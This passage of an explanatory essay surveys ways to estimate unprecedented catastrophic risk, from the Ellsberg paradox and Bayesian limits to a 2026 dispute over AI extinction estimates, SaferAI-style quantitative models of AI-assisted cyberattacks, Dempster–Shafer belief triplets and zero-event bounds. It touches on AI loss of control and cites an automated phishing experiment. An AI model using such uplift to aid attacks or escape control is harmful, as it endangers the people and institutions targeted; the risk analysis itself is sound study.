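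The choices also violate a postulate that Savage considered central, part of what he called the sure-thing principle. Under this postulate, if two options pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect the choice between them. In each pair of bets, both bets pay the same amount if the ball is yellow. Changing that amount from $0 to $100 turns the first pair into the second, yet it reverses most people's preference.

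Ellsberg tried the problem on leading economists and decision theorists. Some kept to the postulates, but others, including Savage himself, violated them and would not change their minds.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, argued that the common choices were errors. He compared two arrangements that use a fair coin toss. The first gives the player the red bet on heads and the black-or-yellow bet on tails. The second gives the black bet on heads and the red-or-yellow bet on tails. In each arrangement, exactly one of the two bets wins whatever colour the ball is, so the chance of a prize is 50 per cent. Yet someone with the common preferences would rather have the first arrangement's bet whichever way the coin lands. Ellsberg replied that adding the coin changed the problem.

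Ellsberg interpreted the choices as reasonable caution, with people acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates. Suppose a player's best guess is that the colours are equally common, and she values each bet halfway between its average payoff on that guess and its average payoff under the least favourable mix. The red bet is then worth about $33 and the black bet about $17, because there may be no black balls. Red-or-yellow is worth $50 and black-or-yellow about $67. She therefore makes the common choices by following a definite rule.

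Caution cannot explain every case of aversion to unknown odds. Consider a game that pays if two balls drawn from an urn match in colour, with the first ball put back before the second draw. An urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls gives a 50 per cent chance of a match, and any other mix gives a better one (a 60–40 split gives 52 per cent). An urn with an unknown mix is therefore never worse than the evenly mixed urn, yet experimenters found that people often avoid it, which looks like a mistake. Ellsberg's original choices are harder to dismiss because the unknown mix could be unfavourable, as the unknown odds could be for a government deciding whether to permit a new technology.

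### Outcomes that nobody has listed

In many catastrophes, unlike in Ellsberg's urn, people don't know all the possible outcomes in advance. Powers (2010), in *Presbyter takes Knight*, tested the Bayesian approach on an insurance problem of this sort, in which the way courts and insurers settle liability claims might change in an unprecedented way. Powers found that Bayesian methods still allow forecasts and decisions, and fail only if the set of possible outcomes is "truly nonmeasurable", which means that there is no consistent way to spread probabilities over it. Powers thought that this would matter only in highly abstract models.

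Assigning a probability to every uncertainty may be less useful in practice than this view suggests. An analyst can always add "something else" to a list of outcomes and give it, say, 5 per cent. But to revise that figure on new evidence, the analyst has to judge how likely the evidence would be if "something else" were true, which is hard to do for an event nobody has imagined. The probability is still coherent, but the analyst loses much of the ability to learn from evidence, which is what makes Bayesian methods attractive.

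### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, agreed. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", prefaced by "I personally think". GDN Online reported that he considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about later ones that might improve themselves.

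Many people outside the industry were alarmed. Axios explained in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that people inside a laboratory can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had given one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the company's next generation of aircraft.

The critics mainly complained that the figure seemed more authoritative than it was. Gold (*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, 2026) argued that people who hear a probability from an alignment lead assume that it comes from expertise and evidence. But no field has a record of predicting an extinction caused by AI. Gold, a software engineer, accepted that Bayesian probabilities can help people to compare and update beliefs, but wanted researchers to warn the public without them. Shendruk (*Stop trusting the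 extinction math*, 2026) called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and said that it rested on the speaker's reputation. Some people who give such figures say much the same. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

The critics have a weak case if they mean that Hubinger should not hold or state such a number. It is coherent to believe that the probability is more than 10 per cent, and Hubinger presented this as a personal belief. Without the number, readers would have had to guess whether the warning meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Gold is right that many listeners will mistake a belief for a measurement, but a speaker can reduce that danger by explaining what the number is based on.

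Coherence does not show whether anyone else should rely on the number. "More than 10 per cent" is a lower bound, so Hubinger would need evidence against smaller values to defend it to a doubter. Hubinger's job is some reason to listen, since staff at AI companies see models before the public does. But outsiders cannot tell how much that experience bears on extinction, and Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

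Waiting to see what happens will not settle which estimate of extinction risk is better. Suppose one person gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 1 per cent. If humanity survives, the outcome favours the second estimate by a factor of only 1.1, because it gave survival a 99 per cent chance and the first gave it 90 per cent.

Cosmos Institute raised the related worry that even a tiny probability can dominate a policy calculation when multiplied by the stakes of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies comes to 800 million expected deaths. Cutting that probability a hundredfold still leaves eight million. A government that accepted any coherent figure could therefore justify enormous spending on almost anyone's guess. It needs a way to choose between guesses, which the subjective view does not supply.

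Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, finds these figures unhelpful. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objected to researchers trading their "p(doom)", the industry's nickname for a personal probability of AI catastrophe. He wanted estimates that depend on what people do, and suggested asking instead for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. The answer would show how someone thinks the catastrophe would happen. Hubinger's post named an outcome and a period but did not explain how AI would kill everyone, so a reader who doubts the 10 per cent has no particular step to dispute.

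## The view that a model of the steps can replace a record

Risk modellers try to supply the steps that a bare figure leaves out. They argue that an unprecedented catastrophe may still consist of events that have happened many times or that someone can test. For example, engineers could learn how often a reactor's pumps fail without waiting for a meltdown. Jackson and colleagues trace the approach to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government report on nuclear power plants. Several groups are now adapting the approach to AI.

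### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers build a fault tree by starting from the failure they want to avoid and working backwards to its causes, which they join with two kinds of gate. At an AND gate, the failure requires every cause to occur, so engineers multiply the causes' probabilities. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so they multiply the probabilities that each cause does not occur and subtract the result from 1. Both rules assume that the causes are independent.

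Suppose a tank at a chemical plant overflows only if the pump fails to switch off and the alarm fails to get anyone to stop the pump. The pump fails to switch off once in 1,000 fillings. The alarm fails if its sensor is broken (2 per cent of the time) or the operator misses it (5 per cent).

Alarm no help (OR): 1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 0.069

Overflow (AND): 0.001 × 0.069 = 0.000069

At 1,000 fillings a year, the plant can expect an overflow about once every 14 or 15 years.

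An event tree works forwards from a first event and branches at each point where things could go better or worse. After an overflow, a wall around the tank holds the spill 95 per cent of the time. If the wall fails, workers close the drain to the river 80 per cent of the time. The spill therefore reaches the river in 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 per cent, of overflows. Together, the two trees imply that the plant pollutes the river about once in 1,450 years.

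A plant that has been open for 20 years probably has no record of polluting the river, but its staff can test the pump and sensor and time the workers in a drill. Anyone who doubts the final figure can challenge a particular input. The trees also help the owner decide what to fix, since a perfect sensor would prevent about 28 per cent of overflows and an operator who never missed the alarm would prevent about 71 per cent.

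*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do with a power grid. Modellers therefore mostly divide up the path from the system to the harm. Many steps on that path are human actions, and researchers can test some of them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 phishing experiment in which an automated system researched its targets and wrote to them. It got 54 per cent to click on a link, about as many as human experts did, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing messages. That is good evidence about one step, but many more steps separate a click from a catastrophe.

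### The six-step method

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how to turn such evidence into an estimate of harm. They developed the method on cyberattacks. Most of them work at SaferAI, a research organisation.

They begin by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, this can give 560 combinations. They drop unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military networks, and favour attacks that are already common or that AI seems likely to change most.

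Next, Murray and colleagues break each scenario into four quantities: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. They then split the chance of success into the steps an attacker must complete. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of what AI can do, but splitting can lose information. An expert asked whether a government's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything known about past break-ins, whereas separate estimates for each way in will omit any way that nobody listed. The team therefore stops splitting a step when it has data on how often the step succeeds but not on how.

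The third stage is a baseline, an estimate of every quantity for attackers who use little or no AI. It relies on past frequencies, incident reports and review by specialists. To check that reviewers would notice bad numbers, the team gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to assess, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting three false figures does not show that the other nine were right.

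The team then chooses indicators of what an AI system can do. It uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap to run on each new system. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they cost more and go out of date when a better system appears. Benchmarks also go out of date, because their scores no longer distinguish between systems that can solve nearly every task. Murray and colleagues therefore use only benchmarks on which the best systems still score well below the maximum. AI has been improving so quickly that few benchmarks meet this condition for long.

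The fifth stage connects the indicators to uplift. The team picks about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, experts estimate how likely attackers would be to complete a given step using an AI system that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. These estimates form a curve from benchmark performance to probability, which analysts can use to produce an estimate for a new system without consulting the experts again. This stage deserves the most scrutiny because the curve is based on expert judgement, even though the benchmark scores are measured.

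Finally, the team combines the estimates using the Monte Carlo method. Each expert has given a best guess, a low value and a high value for every quantity. A computer turns these into a spread of possible values for each quantity, then draws one value at random from each spread and calculates the yearly damage. It repeats the draw and calculation thousands of times, and the variation in the results shows how uncertain the total is.

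### A worked attack chain

Suppose criminals attack hospitals by stealing a password, using it to reach the main servers, and locking the data until the hospital pays. The figures below are invented. In the second column, AI helps only with the first step.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of stealing a password | 10% | 30% |
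| Chance of then reaching the servers | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of then locking the data | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected successful attacks per year | 10 | 30 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million |

The calculation for the first column is 20 × 50 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 × $2 million = $20 million. If AI triples the chance of one step, the total triples to $60 million, an increase of $40 million a year.

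How much AI can add at any one step depends on how often the step already succeeds. AI can at most double criminals' success at locking the data if they already manage it half the time, but it could in principle make them ten times as successful at stealing a password if they now manage that one time in ten. Murray and colleagues therefore don't estimate uplift for cyberattack steps that already succeed more than 85 per cent of the time, because even perfect AI help with such a step would raise the total by less than 18 per cent.

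The threefold increase is also easier to defend than either total. If there are really 200 criminal groups, both totals are ten times too low, but AI still triples the damage. Only someone who uses the totals, such as a government setting a budget, needs a decent count of the groups.

So far every quantity has had a single value, but random sampling varies the values from draw to draw. For the second column, one draw might have 25 groups making 40 attempts each, step chances of 20, 30 and 50 per cent, and damage of $1 million per success, which gives an expected yearly damage of $30 million. Another might have 15 groups making 60 attempts each, step chances of 40, 20 and 50 per cent, and damage of $3 million per success, which gives $108 million. If 90 per cent of the draws come out above $25 million, the analyst can be 90 per cent confident, given the experts' estimates, that the expected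 yearly damage is above $25 million.

That is a claim about average damage, and the damage in any particular year could be very different. Murray and colleagues sample only their uncertainty about the quantities, not the random variation between years, although they note that a second layer of sampling could add it. They also concede that their method probably underestimates the total when losses have a fat tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such events separately. This is a serious gap for catastrophic risk, because people most want to know about the extreme events.

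### Coarser bands

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, think exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false sense of precision. They ask assessors to choose one of nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a factor of ten, and one of six harm levels, which run from at least one death to at least 500 million. A table converts each combination of likelihood and harm into a risk level from 0 to 9.

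In a simple case, the assessor multiplies the chance that an AI system has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone misuses that capability if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If these are 50 per cent, 2 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the result is 1 in 20,000, which falls in the band between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. If the harm would kill at least 40,000 people but fewer than 3.5 million, the risk level is 4.

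An assessor who needs only the right order of magnitude can cover far more scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this approach because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They also require assessors to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each level, so that others can check them.

However, bands hide changes that may matter. A scenario whose probability triples from 2 to 6 per cent stays at the same likelihood level. Nobody can add risk levels together or compare them with the price of a safeguard. The published scale also has no level for chances between one in 100 million and one in a trillion, so it cannot represent the aviation rule's one in a billion. Even estimating a probability to within a factor of ten can still be too difficult. The two sides in the dispute over influenza laboratories would not have come close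 to agreeing on a band.

### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are more elaborate than a chain of steps. A network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain, such as how well attackers can write or whether a company's email filter works. Arrows show which nodes influence which, and a table for each node gives its probabilities for every combination of its causes. When someone learns the state of one node, the computer revises the probabilities of all the nodes that depend on it.

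A network with two nodes can show the revision. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a criminal group has a good AI writing tool. An employee opens the group's malicious email 40 per cent of the time if it has the tool and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The overall chance that the employee opens the email is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 19 per cent. If the employee opens it, the chance that the group has the tool rises to 0.12 ÷ 0.19, or 63 per cent. The chance that a similar employee will open the group's next email then rises from 19 to 29 per cent.

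Bayesian networks can be updated as new evidence arrives and can represent one cause that affects several steps. Jackson and colleagues hope these networks will help replace the vague wording in AI companies' danger thresholds, such as "meaningful" help to an attacker, with probabilities that others can check. Their approach overlaps with that of Murray and colleagues, who use a simplified Bayesian network for their final calculation.

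The probability tables are the main difficulty. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 32 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Someone also has to keep the network up to date as attackers and defenders change their methods. Jackson and colleagues have built only small illustrative networks and report that there is still no standard way to turn an AI test result into a probability.

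Proponents argue that networks can give meaningful results when data are scarce, and cite their use for ship collisions and ecological damage. But with little data, the output mostly reflects the experts' starting estimates. The network usefully makes those estimates consistent with each other, but it cannot make them accurate.

### The uses of an unfinished model

Murray and colleagues believe that building a model is worthwhile in itself, because it shows how the harm would come about and where evidence is missing. Adding numbers helps find bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers back or that AI makes much easier. In the hospital example, separating the computer networks might cut the chance of reaching the servers from 20 to 5 per cent. Expected damage with AI would then be $15 million, less than before AI.

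Analysts can also use a model to find where they disagree. If one expects $20 million of damage and another expects $60 million, they can compare their inputs and might find that they differ only about stolen passwords. They could then run an experiment on that step.

The third claim is that people will notice when a numerical model is wrong. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is compatible with almost any outcome. If a model implies ten times the damage and yearly losses do not change, its makers have to review it. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts that ransomware groups will carry out many more attacks of a certain kind once AI masters a benchmark called BountyBench, enough for security firms to notice.

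Such checks are difficult. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems and attack trends change together, so it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. Errors in different steps could also cancel out and leave a total that looks right. Jackson and colleagues observe in their survey of open problems that there may be nothing to check against for the worst events, because the model is meant to prevent the outcomes that would test it.

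The survey suggests using several models with different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard first, and a decision-maker may need only the ranking. But agreement is weaker evidence if the models share data or experts, and Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Limits that the modellers accept

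No one has a list of every way in which AI could cause a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues say their choice of scenarios leans towards attacks that were common in the past, and might miss something like an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of computer worm. They think this is tolerable for forecasts of about a year. Within each scenario, a modeller would normally add a small allowance for routes to success that nobody has listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

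They therefore offer no figure for the total risk from AI. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' survey thought that many current methods in effect give a lower bound, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound does not help a regulator decide whether a system is safe enough to release. It also holds only if the estimates for the covered scenarios are not too high, which is hard to guarantee when many of those estimates come from experts.

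Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks. They believe it will also work for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, because each has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They note, though, that a baseline without AI does not apply in the same way to loss of control.

Proponents of this view do not claim that modelling the steps works for diffuse risks that build up through knock-on effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. If thousands of employers each use AI to replace a few workers, there may be no attacker to count and no single attempt that succeeds or fails, so it is unclear which quantities the modeller would multiply.

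## The view that ignorance should be reported separately from probability

An expert can state a probability even when nobody can say which quantities to multiply to calculate it. Some risk analysts want experts to report their ignorance as a separate number, because a probability alone doesn't show how much the expert doesn't know. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues for this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He thinks probability works best for uncertainty that comes from chance, whereas uncertainty about an AI catastrophe comes mainly from ignorance.

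### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the three sides you have seen, one has a star and two are blank. You have evidence of a star on one side in six, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. You have evidence against a star on only two sides, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones and say 1/3, but the true chance could be anywhere from 1/6, if the hidden sides are all blank, to 4/6, if they all have stars. Once you have seen every side, Belief and Plausibility both equal the true chance.

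The terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the certainty that the event will happen, and Plausibility is Belief plus ignorance.

A fair coin has the triplet [0.5, 0.5, 0] for heads. *Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2026) gives [0, 0, 1] for a coin that nobody knows anything about, with all the weight on ignorance. Scott Alexander would put the probability of heads at 50 per cent for both coins.

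Lohn turns a triplet into a probability by dividing the certainty for the event by the total certainty for and against it. An expert who says that AI has a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe might hold the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], which means the expert claims to know everything relevant and regards the outcome as a gamble with known odds. An expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would also say 25 per cent, because 0.001 ÷ 0.004 = 0.25, but has almost no evidence either way. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25 per cent for the first expert and 99.7 per cent for the second.

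The ignorant expert's figure is also fragile. If the certainty for catastrophe rose from 0.001 to 0.003, the stated probability would jump from 25 to 50 per cent, although the expert would still know almost nothing. A government that heard only "25 per cent" would not know that a little research might change the figure greatly.

Lohn hopes that triplets will show where experts disagree. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25 per cent, and a sceptical group put it at 0.1 per cent. Both groups could have had the same Belief in extinction, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] respectively, and disagreed only about the case against extinction and how much they don't know. Lohn suspects from their arguments that their Beliefs did differ, but nobody had asked the groups the questions that would settle it.

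Lohn therefore suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers are still expert opinions, and Lohn accepts that policymakers should be just as sceptical of them. Experts have also had less practice at giving them. The resulting triplet describes ignorance honestly, but it is very hard to prove wrong. Outcomes can reveal that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but almost any run of outcomes fits a Belief of 0.1 per cent and a Plausibility of 99.7 per cent.

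### Combining sources that conflict

Suppose two experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe, and each has independent evidence. The combined answer depends heavily on what they mean by the remaining 85 and 80 per cent. Lohn works through the possibilities:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule for combining | Certainty for | Certainty against | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 0 | 0.68 |
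| Evidence against | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

If the remainder is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so their evidence for it accumulates. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which leaves a Belief of 0.32.

If the remainder is evidence against catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. Their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and their agreement on its absence is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule, the standard one, discards the conflict and divides the two agreement figures by their sum, 0.71. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. The same two opening figures can therefore produce a Belief of 3 per cent (Yager's rule), 4 per cent (Dempster's rule) or 32 per cent (if the remainder is treated as ignorance).

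Both rules also assume that the experts have separate evidence. If the experts have read the same articles, combining their judgments with either rule counts those articles twice. Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging for such cases, which are probably common among AI experts.

Dempster's rule can give very odd results when sources conflict strongly. The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). One doctor is 99 per cent certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1 per cent. Another is 99 per cent certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1 per cent. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calculates the conflict between them as 0.9999. They agree only on a tumour, at 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule divides this by 1 − 0.9999, which gives 1, so it makes the tumour certain although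 both doctors thought it very unlikely.

Ordinary probability gives the same answer if one treats the doctors' figures as independent evidence, because each doctor has completely ruled out the other's diagnosis. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) attributes the result to the rule's assumption that both experts are fully reliable, and describes a remedy in which the analyst discounts each expert before combining their figures. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90 per cent reliable and assigns the other 10 per cent to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion about 47 per cent each and the tumour only 1 per cent.

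Theorists still dispute whether the rule is at fault. According to the R package dst's *Zadeh Example*, Rolf Haenni showed in 2005 that the trouble came mostly from how Zadeh modelled the case. *DSmT*, a paper that promotes rival rules, objects that Haenni solved a modified version of the problem. In practice, the result depends heavily on the discount, which someone has to choose. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with different and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming.

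### Catastrophes missing from the list

A triplet describes how much an expert knows about a stated outcome, but there may be catastrophes that no one has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this a deeper problem than Knightian uncertainty, in which people can name the events but don't know their probabilities. A regulator assessing a new drug might not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors can recognise and count cases of liver damage, which nobody can do for a harm that no one has thought of.

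Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on the record covers only the catastrophes that have happened, and may assume that nothing worse is possible. Carpenter and colleagues want institutions to keep imagining new ones, in the following steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, including who acts, in what order and where someone could have stopped it.
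2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. The agency combines these figures with estimates for catastrophes that have happened, publishes the story and the result, and starts again.

Suppose past events imply average losses of $50 million a year. The agency then describes a new kind of attack, which the underwriters expect once in 200 years at a cost of $10 billion. That adds $50 million a year and doubles the estimate. An analyst without the programme who had a 20 per cent chance of thinking of the attack would underestimate annual losses by $40 million on average.

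This is the central result of Carpenter and colleagues' model, but much of it follows from their assumptions. In the main model, underwriters can misjudge the damage, but their errors are assumed to average out to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerate unfamiliar dangers, each new story could make the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues also note that one inflated estimate could wrongly push the total past a regulator's limit, especially in the early rounds. They keep the writers and underwriters separate so that the underwriters can read a frightening story sceptically and give it a low probability.

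### The terrorism insurance scenarios

The proposal has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. According to the GAO, the US government's audit office, insurers generally stopped covering terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Congress responded with a 2002 law under which the government shares the largest losses. Attacks are too rare for insurers to learn much from past claims, so every year since 2017 the Treasury has given them a hypothetical attack to assess.

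The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo jet over a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and simultaneously launch a cyberattack that shuts down a large cloud provider, whose services return in stages over a week. The instructions specify the building damage at each distance from the blast and the share of insured workers killed. Based on the totals in the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), insurers projected losses of roughly $14.5 billion, nearly $13 billion of it from the cyberattack. They projected about $1.5 billion for the previous year's scenario, which was set in Newark.

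The exercise shows that insurers can estimate the cost of an event that has never happened, because they know what they have insured and the Treasury tells them the physical damage. But the Treasury does not ask them how likely the attack is. The precedent therefore supports only the half of Carpenter and colleagues' proposal that involves estimating cost, and not the harder half, which involves estimating probability.

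The detail that helps insurers estimate a scenario's damage also makes its probability harder to estimate. An explosion at those exact coordinates at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters would have to decide which similar attacks the scenario represents, which is the reference class problem again. They would also have to make sure no two scenarios covered the same attacks, or the total would count those attacks twice.

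The stories can be useful even if the probabilities are poor, because a story that shows where someone could have prevented the disaster suggests a safeguard. But the agency cannot tell how much risk remains unimagined, however many stories it writes. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a long list might even make analysts overconfident about what is missing from it.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

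When the evidence doesn't support a single probability, analysts can state a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes reporting such ranges with a separate judgement of how strong the knowledge behind them is, to help decision-makers choose whether to act or gather more data.

Suppose an electricity company would lose $1 billion if a severe solar storm destroyed its main transformers. Partial protection costs $10 million and would cut the loss to $300 million. Full protection costs $80 million and would cut it to $100 million. The table gives the average cost of each option, in millions of dollars, for several probabilities of a storm during the equipment's lifetime.

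| Option | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 99.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 10 | 100 | 997 |
| Partial protection | 10 | 13 | 40 | 309 |
| Full protection | 80 | 81 | 90 | 180 |

If engineers put the probability between 1 and 10 per cent, partial protection is a good choice. It costs only $3 million more than the cheapest option at 1 per cent and is the cheapest at 10 per cent. Analysts call such a choice robust. They can apply the same idea to scenarios without probabilities by looking for a policy with acceptable results in every scenario.

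A Bayesian would object that the company must still choose, and that its choice implies a view about the probability, as the town's choice about the flood barrier did. Partial protection has the lowest average cost only if the chance of a storm is between about 1.4 and 35 per cent, so a company that buys it for that reason might as well state that range.

The objection is stronger when the range is wide. The ignorant expert's Belief and Plausibility, read as a range, run from 0.1 to 99.7 per cent, though Lohn cautions that these values are not always limits on a probability, particularly when sources conflict. Each of the three options is the cheapest somewhere in that range, so the range alone doesn't rule out any of them. The company could prepare for the worst by buying full protection, but it would then be spending $80 million because it knows so little. By the same rule, it would have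 to spend heavily on every other danger it knew little about. Lohn suggests that high Plausibility may motivate more aggressive policy, whereas Carpenter and colleagues warn that imagining the end of the world should not automatically lead to the strictest regulation.

One reply is to keep ignorance separate while gathering evidence and convert it into a probability only when a decision is due. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes Philippe Smets's method for doing this, which divides the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. Lohn's formula gives 25 per cent for both experts' triplets, whereas Smets's method gives 25 per cent for the confident expert's and 49.9 per cent for the ignorant expert's. In the solar storm example, the company should buy partial protection at 25 per cent and full protection at 49.9 per cent, so its decision could depend on which conversion it uses.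 Like Alexander's 50 per cent, the result of equal division also depends on how someone has divided up the outcomes.

A better reply is that a range too wide to settle the decision gives the company a reason to find out more before spending $80 million, if it can wait. Bayesians can reach the same conclusion by spreading their belief over several possible storm rates, as the engineer did with the untested valves. Lohn objects that the evidence rarely justifies any particular spread. If the company cannot wait, it has to choose a spread, a conversion formula or a rule such as preparing for the worst, and a doubter can challenge that choice as easily as a single probability.

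## What past events and near misses can support

Skeptics usually accept a count of past cases more readily than a formula an analyst has chosen. If a catastrophe has never happened, analysts can still count the years without one. The strength of that evidence depends on how many years there are and whether the danger stayed the same throughout.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an event has a chance p of happening in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p that would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

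(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations of one kind without a death can rule out a death rate above about 5 per cent, but a rate just below that could still worry a patient.

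No nuclear war has occurred in the 81 years since the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. If each year counts as a trial, the upper bound is 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent a year, which is one nuclear war every 27 years on average. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a nuclear war. The record also gives no lower bound, since a risk of zero would produce the same record.

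A Bayesian can get a single estimate from the same record, but the estimate depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who began by treating every yearly rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would now estimate 1.2 per cent on average. Another standard starting point, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 per cent, leads to 0.6 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting results, and recommends using whatever real information is available.

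Treating the upper bound as an estimate causes other errors. A new operation with no deaths in 50 patients has an upper bound of 6 per cent, so it could look more dangerous than an old one with a measured death rate of 4 per cent only because fewer people have had it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in such comparisons, and adds that combining several of these bounds makes the result even more pessimistic.

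The record for natural hazards is much longer. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated the natural risk from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 87,000, our species would have had about a 10 per cent chance of surviving this long. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been one in a million, so they consider it almost certain that the natural risk is lower than that. This limit covers all natural hazards combined, including any that nobody has identified, but they say that no similar guarantee exists for dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological war.

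### The limits of testing

Engineers can run a system until it fails instead of waiting for a record to build up. But under the clean-record rule, proving extreme reliability takes a very long time. To show that a program meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without such a failure.

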